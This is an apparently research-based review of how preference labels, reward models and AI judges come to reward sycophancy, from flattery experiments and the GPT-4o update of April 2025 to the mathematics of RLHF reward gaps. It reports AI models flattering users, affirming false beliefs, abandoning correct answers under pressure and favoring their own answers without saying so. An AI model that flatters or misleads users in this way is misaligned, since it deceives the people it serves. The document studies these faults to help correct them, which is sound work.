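The effect was at least as large when the dispute belonged to someone else. Labelers might therefore side with a user even without a personal stake, especially if a project tells them to put themselves in the user's place. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in length, the disputes they covered and whether participants could reply.

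Tone probably does not explain the preference. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from affirmation by presenting each response in either a friendly, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants found both kinds of AI objective at the same rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that this finding comes from participants' written impressions, in which words such as "objective" and "fair" were about equally common for both. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who write "fair" unprompted may mean different things by it, and those who thought the AI was biased may not have mentioned it. It still suggests that many people did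 not notice that the AI was flattering them.

Each participant rated only one kind of AI, so nobody compared an affirming response with a critical one. Seeing the two together might have drawn attention to the flattery, or it might equally have made the critical response look harsher.

#### Liking agreement or disliking contradiction

People may prefer an affirming chatbot to a disagreeable one because they enjoy agreement, because they resent contradiction, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) cites this ambiguity as its reason for using a neutral chatbot as the main comparison. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral responses as approval.

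Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer some evidence that people dislike being contradicted. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, including a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

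On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of the three scales. In separate tests, the strongly sycophantic version changed correct answers so often under pressure that its accuracy fell to 8.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version.

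Extra agreement seems not to have raised satisfaction, but there was little room for improvement. The ordinary model already agreed with users 72 percent of the time on one test where a neutral model would score 50, and its satisfaction rating averaged 4.41 out of 5. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so some of the lower ratings may be complaints about tone, which a labeler could reasonably make.

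### When people prefer a balanced answer

Other research suggests that people do not always reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite four studies to support the claim that AI systems seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge mistaken premises. The largest body of evidence comes from a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 language models gave to 30 political questions.

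Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant. Republicans also rated answers with a Republican slant higher in quality than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for answers with a Democratic slant, which looks like self-agreement.

The finding may be partly circular, because the survey relied on people's own judgments of which answers were slanted. People who see answers they agree with as unbiased, as the participants in the chatbot experiments did, will judge some of those answers unslanted and then rate them highly. This cannot be the whole explanation, since even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models.

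Another part of the research avoids this problem. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to take a neutral stance, so the researchers, rather than the raters, decided which answers were meant to be neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people found these answers less biased and higher in quality, and were more likely to trust them. The neutral answers also used more words such as "balance" and "complex", so some people may have been responding to a careful tone.

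These results are compatible with the chatbot experiments. The survey questions asked, for example, whether the United States should keep the death penalty, without saying what the user thought. Raters could favor their own beliefs, but they had no user to side with and no one was challenging their opinions. Most of the questions were also about values, and a balanced answer to such a question is often the most useful. On a factual question, the balanced answer may be wrong, and a labeler who prefers it would reward false balance.

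The label also depends on which responses are compared. Labelers who see a balanced answer next to a partisan one may well pick the balanced one, even if the partisan one favors their side. When both answers are partisan, they have no balanced answer to pick, and the party differences in Hall's ratings suggest that the label could depend on who is labeling.

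## Traces of belief in preference data, reward models and AI judges

In the experiments described so far, people judged arguments and answers that researchers had prepared. Real preference datasets come from ordinary labeling work and rarely record what the labelers believed. Researchers can check whether the preferred responses lean toward the user's view or one political side, but they have to infer why.

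### Agreement with the user in human labels

To find out what human labels reward, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew 15,000 pairs of responses at random from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which response the labeler had preferred:

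$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})$$

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if there is no difference. Each weight α measures how much its feature counts when all the others are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward written as a weighted sum of features. The resulting model predicted 71.3 percent of the labels that Sharma and colleagues held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 percent.

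Other things being equal, the labels somewhat favored responses that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and they also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 points, from 50 to 56 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. When Sharma and colleagues varied the details of the analysis, matching the user was always among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest.

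The control for truthfulness depends on how accurately GPT-4 judged what was true. Users are often right, and where GPT-4 failed to recognize that, labelers who picked the correct answer would appear to have picked it because it agreed with the user. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for accuracy.

The analysis also can't tell whether crowdworkers were favoring their own opinions or siding with the user. The dataset doesn't include their opinions, and they were judging from the user's position, so both motives would usually have favored the same response. The regression does show that a reward model could learn from these labels to lean modestly toward whatever the user already thinks.

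In a separate test in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers judge responses to someone else's mistaken belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers, without internet access, each chose between a response that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, those to which Claude 2 had assigned a higher probability of being true.

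That decline suggests that some workers shared the mistakes or were persuaded by the responses, since either would make them do worse as the mistakes became more plausible. Politeness would give them little reason to agree more with a plausible mistake than with a silly one. Nobody asked the workers what they believed beforehand, so the test can't distinguish shared mistakes from persuasion. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

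The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on human and AI labels, scored the agreeing response above a bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. Much of that may have been a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no details. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

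#### When the user is right

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user's claim isn't valid. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to three public datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (choices collected from people in five countries). An AI grader marked how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 checked examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92 percent of the time.

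| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Share preferring the more agreeable response, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, partly because ties are so common. The last column leaves out ties. When one response agreed more than the other, labelers in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena chose it about 59 percent of the time. That is slightly above the 56 percent upper limit that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, but the 59 percent figure also includes the effects of everything else that tends to accompany agreement, such as correctness.

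The picture changes when the claims are sorted by validity. These figures show how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

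In hh-rlhf, the preference for agreement nearly disappeared when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. In Chatbot Arena, it was larger for invalid claims (+23.4) than for contested ones (+19.6). This contrast fits the author-coupling conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters normally write the prompt themselves, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, their users and the models that wrote the responses. The table lists any category with more than 100 cases. If the invalid category had only slightly more than that, its Chatbot Arena figure would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. The preference would still be above zero, but it might not be larger than the one for contested claims.

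Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, labelers may choose the better response every time and still teach the reward model to favor agreement itself. They did not train a model to test this.

#### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case in which labels from users may have gone wrong is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

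In *Expanding on Sycophancy*, OpenAI suggested that the new reward signal from users' clicks, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

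OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much the clicks contributed. Because the people clicking were the users themselves, their motives also cannot be inferred from their clicks. The trial had the same weakness as the reward signal. If users like being agreed with, asking them whether they like the new model will not reveal that it agrees with them too much.

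### Political and social slant

Labels can also reflect the views of a group of labelers, regardless of what the user thinks. Some of the early evidence came from people who labeled social media posts as toxic or harmless. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to label anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to label posts in African American English as toxic. Something else about these annotators could also have caused the difference. Preference labels compare two texts instead of rating one, but for both kinds of label, the choice of labelers can change what a model learns.

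Researchers can look for such views in a reward model by having it score political statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. They tested three public reward models that developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

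Fulay and colleagues' next experiment makes it doubtful that left-leaning labelers explain the lean in reward models. They trained 12 reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts: one from Wikipedia, one from school-level science, one from questions that invite common misconceptions, and one of simple facts that AI models had generated. They removed the political content, which made up about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of the others. Even so, 11 of the 12 reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher.

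False statements and right-leaning statements may share some wording, such as more frequent use of "not", but this probably doesn't explain most of the slant. Fulay and colleagues tested this explanation with a much simpler model that only detects short sequences of words. It reproduced the slant for the generated facts but not for the other three collections.

Some of the slant may reflect accuracy. On climate change, for example, a left-leaning statement may agree more closely with the scientific evidence, and a reward model that has learned to prefer the truth should prefer it. Accuracy can't explain a preference on questions of value. The lean also varied by topic, and both the ordinary and the fact-trained reward models tended to prefer the right-leaning statements on taxes. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's statements better than the other's, though Fulay and colleagues checked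 them for quality.

#### Which groups the scores match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with people's answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer, then converted the scores into percentages. A model matches a group well if its percentages are close to those of the group's answers.

The best matches included Southerners, people with less formal education and people earning under $30,000 a year. Liberals and conservatives both ranked low, and people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative ranked lower. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across the seven models (average rank correlation 0.67).

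The two studies measured different things, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the left slant even though both tested UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model. Fulay and colleagues recorded which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Elle measured how closely a whole spread of answers matched a group's. Suppose a reward model gives "agree" 52 percent and "disagree" 48 percent on every question. It leans toward "agree" each time, yet it matches a divided group much better than one in which 90 percent agree. A reward model could therefore lean slightly left and still match committed liberals poorly. Which measure matters more depends on how developers use the scores. Further training rewards the higher-scoring answer even if its lead is small.

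#### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text which words and ideas tend to go together. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that these associations survive training on preference labels.

Researchers had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores differed according to the language model each developer had started from. Reward models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those based on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a Llama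 and a Gemma reward model on the same preferences, and the Llama model's top answers were variations of "Freedom", while the Gemma model's were variations of "Love".

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical labels and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third or so of training on about 77,000 preferences, and then stayed roughly constant. More training data brought the models closer together, but the gap largely disappeared only with about 100,000 pairs or more. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even then. The original language models already had the same preferences before this training.

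Identical labels can therefore produce reward models with different values, and, judging by the factual reward models, a political slant can appear without political labels. To attribute a slant to labelers, researchers would have to train the same base model on labels from people with opposing beliefs and compare the results. Christian and colleagues found that more labels narrowed the gap, so labelers still matter, but the findings suggest that labels have the least influence where there are few of them, as is likely for any one disputed subject. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers and two broad kinds of value, so it isn't clear how strongly the base model influences the scores of long, factual responses.

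### What sways an AI judge

AI judges now supply many of the labels, and they too have expectations from their earlier training. A direct test would show a judge matched responses with the same reasoning but different conclusions, as Deans-Browne and Singmann nearly did with people. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and the closest evidence comes from simple logic problems. For example, "Everything made of metal sinks. This ship is made of metal. Therefore this ship sinks" is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports testing 14 models on problems like this, varying whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable. Most of the models did better when logic and intuition gave the same answer, as people do.

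The models in that study were solving problems rather than grading someone else's answers, but lists of known biases in AI judges include a related fault. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores broken steps in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct. This is harmless if the goal is only to get correct answers, but it is an error if the goal is to reward good reasoning.

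There is less evidence that AI judges share people's wishes. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position on an energy law. The models' answers did not follow the human pattern closely in any of the four studies. This does not show that the models are unbiased. They had no party to be loyal to, many gave too few usable answers to analyze, and their ratings of arguments did not always match the opinions they gave.

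*Judge AI* (2026) offers clearer evidence, from legal cases that researchers had previously given to human judges and law students. The human judges were influenced by how sympathetic a party was, though this was legally irrelevant. The AI models, like the students, disregarded it. An AI judge may therefore be less likely than a person to favor a response out of sympathy, but it may still favor a conclusion that its training has made seem likely.

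#### Hints and labels

Researchers can give an AI judge an expectation by adding a hint, much as Koehler gave beliefs to graduate students. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved successfully. One had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert check, that the work had a problem. Despite the evidence it had found, that judge failed the work and scored it 0.70, compared with 0.99 from the judge without the warning. This is more like deference to an expert than a prior belief, but here too, identical work received a different verdict because of what the judge had read beforehand.

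A judge's explanation may not reveal such an influence. *The Silent Judge* (2025) kept pairs of responses the same but swapped the labels giving their date or source. On a set of creative writing, GPT-4o chose a response 16 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were reversed. Google's Gemini shifted by only 4 points. Judges also preferred responses labeled as human to those labeled as AI-written. They never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

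AI judges also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Since the other judges ranked the same answers lower, the favored answers are unlikely to have simply been better. This resembles self-agreement, since a model that wrote an answer will tend to reach the same conclusion again. It could equally be a preference for familiar wording, because the rankings don't show whether a model favored the wording or the conclusion.

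More capable judges do better on some of these tests. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model changed 32 percent of its verdicts when the two responses were swapped, while several stronger MiniMax models changed 12 to 15 percent. Order bias is easy to correct by judging each pair in both orders, but this would not remove a bias toward a conclusion, because that bias follows the response to either position.

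#### Avoiding undesirable answers

Some errors of AI judges look like a bias toward the socially acceptable answer. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models of about 7 billion parameters each on six tweet-labeling tasks. Their errors went in opposite directions. Zephyr labeled 73 percent of the offensive tweets as inoffensive, while Mistral labeled 60 percent of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen 53 percent.

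On abortion, all three models underestimated how many tweets took a firm position. According to the dataset's labels, 67.5 percent of the tweets opposed abortion. Zephyr labeled 27.9 percent as opposed, and the other two labeled 43.9 percent each, because they classed too many opposing tweets as neutral. Telling the models to be safe and fair made this error worse for two of the three. A judge that mistakes firm positions for neutral ones might also have trouble telling a balanced response from a partisan one.

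Zephyr's hate speech results also show how an average can mislead. It missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others, but these errors cancelled out, so its estimate that 43.0 percent of the tweets were hateful was exactly right. All three models are much weaker than the leading judges of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. It is more informative that the models leaned in opposite directions, which suggests that a developer can't assume which way an untested judge will lean.

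*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models showed little favoritism toward particular groups of human annotators. The study compared 75,223 labels from three models with those of human annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models were at most about 5 percentage points more likely to agree with one group than another, and the favored group changed from one dataset to the next. Disagreement among the human annotators was a far better predictor of whether the models would agree with them. But the study grouped annotators by gender, race and education, and did not compare those with different political beliefs, where Sap and colleagues had found differences.

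#### Siding with whoever seems to be asking

An AI model can also appear to have an opinion when it is partly adapting to the person asking. Studies that give models political questionnaires usually place them on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That figure fell to 14 to 43 percent when the question came from "a conservative Republican" and rose to 85 to 93 percent when it came from a progressive Democrat.

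Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models treat an anonymous questionnaire as coming from someone who expects a left-leaning answer. When asked which option the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time. This doesn't show why the models gave their own answers, because a model can misdescribe its reasons. The six models were answering surveys, not labeling responses, but an AI judge also reads a prompt that may reveal the user's politics. Its label could then reflect a lean from training, an adjustment to suit the user, or both, much as a human label can.

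Developers can introduce the same problem through a judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that applied these rubrics. For 20 qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement, they compared a rubric that emphasized the quality with one that favored its opposite. The rubric that emphasized the quality produced more unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, with an average of 39.9 percent compared with 36.9 percent. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. A judge with no leaning on a subject can therefore produce labels that favor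 the user's opinion if its rubric rewards agreement.

### AI reviewers of research papers

AI models now review papers on a large scale. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) notes that the AAAI-26 conference attached an AI-generated review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers, for senior committee members to see. Nobody seems to have repeated Mahoney's experiment with an AI reviewer by changing a paper's results and keeping its method, so it is unknown whether AI reviewers favor positive or expected results. The experiment would be easier with AI reviewers than it was with people, because the same model can review each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other.

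AI reviewers may prefer positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models learn from a scientific literature in which most published findings are positive, so they may have seen too few failures to recognize flawed work. It proposes testing this hypothesis by giving an AI reviewer examples of failed research and checking whether it then finds more errors.

Many AI reviewers are generous. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) compared six OpenAI models with human reviewers on 137 manuscripts. o3 and GPT-5 accepted roughly 67 percent, about as many as the human reviewers, but often chose different papers. Others accepted more than 98 percent. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution", which appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared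 with 44 of 192 human reviews.

How generously AI reviewers score papers depends on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers on a ten-point scale. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower than human reviewers did at two of the three conferences.

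Li and colleagues found that the models overrated weaker papers in particular. Unlike overrating every paper equally, this can affect preference labels. It narrows the gap between good and bad work, so a small preference for one conclusion would be enough to change their order. AI reviewers may also miss the flaws that should separate two papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that the models it tested missed verified errors and even described figures they had not been given.

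*Prestige over merit* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini identical papers under invented authors, and the papers fared worse when the authors came from less prestigious institutions. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to matched human-written ones. When people compared the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most strongly favored the AI-written paper, they judged the human-written paper better in 56.7 percent of cases and the AI-written one better in 33.3 percent. AI reviewers can therefore respond to cues other than the quality of the research. This makes it plausible that a paper's results also affect their judgments, but does not establish it.

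If AI reviewers do prefer certain results, adding more of them might not help. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The study found a 21.0 percent overlap between the points raised by two AI reviewers, compared with 3.1 percent for two human reviewers.

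## How biased labels change the trained model

Users sometimes ask an AI model to confirm something false. One prompt in a public test set asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when preference labels will make a model agree with false beliefs like this one more often than before. They count any such agreement as sycophancy, so their results apply whether labelers share the user's mistake or side with the user despite knowing better.

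### From labels to a reward gap

Labelers may compare two responses that agree with the user, two that correct the user, or one of each (a mixed pair). If both responses agree, the label can teach the reward model which one is clearer, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting. Only mixed pairs can teach it that, so the analysis measures labelers' bias on mixed pairs alone.

For each mixed pair, let p be the probability that a labeler chooses the agreeing response. The bias statistic is the average log-odds of that choice:

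$$\text{bias} = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The bias is zero if labelers choose each response half the time, and positive if the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are positive on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. With unlimited labels, the bias therefore equals the reward gap, which is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus the average reward of the correcting ones.

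This equality holds only if one score per response can explain the labelers' choices. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which labelers prefer response B to D 98 percent of the time, D to C 94 percent of the time, and C to B 64 percent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The bias is 0.32 in favor of agreement, but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that a positive bias guarantees a positive reward gap if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

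Even when scores fit the choices perfectly, agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 percent of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins about 54 percent of all mixed comparisons. The average log-odds, though, are

$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.36 - 0.46 \approx -0.09$$

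A few large losses for agreement can outweigh many narrow wins, so a project cannot tell whether the gap is positive or negative just by counting how often labelers chose agreement.

### From a reward gap to the model's answers

In the last step of RLHF, training raises the model's reward while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. If training struck the ideal balance between the two, the probability of each response y would be

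$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here r is the reward, and β is the optimization strength, equal to one divided by the penalty weight. Z is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> over the starting model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

From this formula, Shapira and colleagues derive the change in how often the model agrees:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

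A is 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. The covariance is positive, and agreement rises, exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses have a higher average e<sup>βr</sup> than its correcting ones. When optimization is weak, this condition reduces to the agreeing responses having a higher average reward.

Stronger optimization gives extra weight to the highest-scoring responses, so the average gap can be a poor guide to whether agreement will rise or fall. In the example with the gap of −0.09, very weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement, but a strength of 5 would raise the model's agreement rate from 30 percent to about 75 percent. Training would almost eliminate the terrible tenth of agreeing responses and favor the rest, which score higher than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few outstanding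 corrections make strong optimization reduce agreement despite a positive average gap.

### A worked example

The calculation is simpler if all agreeing responses to a prompt have one reward and all correcting responses have another. Then training multiplies the odds of agreeing by a single factor:

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$$

Suppose 60 percent of labelers share the user's misconception and choose the agreeing response 80 percent of the time. The other 40 percent know it is false but still choose the agreeing response 25 percent of the time. The agreeing response then gets 58 percent of the labels (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 25), which gives a reward gap of 0.32.

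At a strength of 5, that gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 5. A model that started out agreeing 30 percent of the time (odds of 0.43) ends up agreeing about 68 percent of the time (odds of about 2.15).

If the two groups of labelers differ only in this belief, and holding it never makes anyone less likely to choose agreement, then 55 of every 100 labels are belief-confirming. Of these, 33 favor agreement and 22 favor correction. The other 45 would be the same whatever the labeler believed, and of those, 25 favor agreement and 20 favor correction.

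The result depends heavily on optimization strength. At a strength of 1, the same labels would raise agreement only from 30 to 37 percent. A strength of 5 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.2. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used that weight in *Pressure, What Pressure?* to train models to resist pressure from users, but their rewards were on a different scale, so this doesn't establish that 5 is typical.

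The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same gap and a strength of 5 would raise that to about 5 percent. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B started with such a strong tendency to disagree that a reward for sycophancy shifted it only slowly.

A strong starting tendency can also override the labelers' preferences, even when the reward model reproduces them perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, where the trained model discards a minority opinion, "preference collapse". For example, at a strength of 1, a model that gives one answer 99 percent of the time would still give it 98.6 percent of the time after training on labels that favored the other answer 58 to 42.

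### Why majority votes can make it worse

Keeping the majority choice from five labels per pair, as a project might do to remove mistakes, strengthens the bias toward agreement in the worked example. If each of five randomly chosen labelers has a 58 percent chance of choosing agreement, the majority chooses it about 65 percent of the time. The reward gap grows from 0.32 to 0.61, and the trained model agrees about 90 percent of the time instead of 68 percent.

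The table compares this with two other groups. In the first, only 20 percent of labelers share the misconception. In the second, all the labelers know the right answer but choose the agreeing response by accident 42 percent of the time. In every case, the model starts at 30 percent agreement and the strength is 5.

| Labelers | Labels used | Labels for agreement | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
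|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% share the misconception | Single labels | 58% | 0.32 | 68% |
| 60% share the misconception | Majority of five | 65% | 0.61 | 90% |
| 20% share the misconception | Single labels | 36% | −0.58 | 2% |
| 20% share the misconception | Majority of five | 25% | −1.09 | 0.2% |
| All know better but are careless | Single labels | 42% | −0.32 | 8% |
| All know better but are careless | Majority of five | 35% | −0.61 | 2% |

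Careless labelers make their mistakes independently, so a majority vote corrects many of those mistakes. It can't correct a mistake that most labelers believe. Voting increases the lead of whichever response labelers already favor, and with these numbers they favor agreeing with the user once more than about 45 percent of them share the misconception. Below that point, majority voting trains the model to correct users more often.

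Labelers who work independently can still shift the overall rate at which a certain kind of response is chosen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a fifth of the labels come from people whose circumstances make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose that kind of response, which raises the overall rate by 3 points. A rise from 50 to 53 percent creates a reward gap of about 0.12. At a strength of 5, even this small gap would move a model from 30 to 44 percent agreement.

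Correlation among labelers also makes the size of the lean harder to estimate. Under a standard formula for clustered samples, 1,000 labelers who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. A project could therefore have far less evidence about its labelers' biases than one would expect from its headcount. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labelers.

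Carelessness and bias can also be hard to separate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who rated content's harmfulness less consistently also tended to rate it as less harmful. Pure noise would not shift ratings in one direction. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters instead of the whole pool reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. Dropping raters who seem unreliable may therefore change the majority verdict as well as reduce noise.

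### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models trained on human preferences favor agreement. They took questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and AQuA, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with the reward models.

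Agreeing responses had a higher average reward than corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, which is often enough for the wrong incentive to matter. The proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

Some of this tilt may come from style. The instruction to support the user could produce a more encouraging or confident tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no clear mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

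Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts behavior. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Increasing N strengthens the optimization without further training. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward tilted toward agreement, and less often on prompts where it tilted toward correction.

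This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses, but it shows that a tilt measured on responses written under instructions carries over to responses a different model writes without them. Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterward. That comparison involved a single pair of models, so it is weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

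An earlier experiment shows that the direction of the effect can depend on the reward model. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the feedback. They generated up to 32 comments and used a reward model to select the best one. As the number of comments grew, the selected feedback followed the user's opinion more closely with the reward model UltraRM and less closely with Starling-RM.

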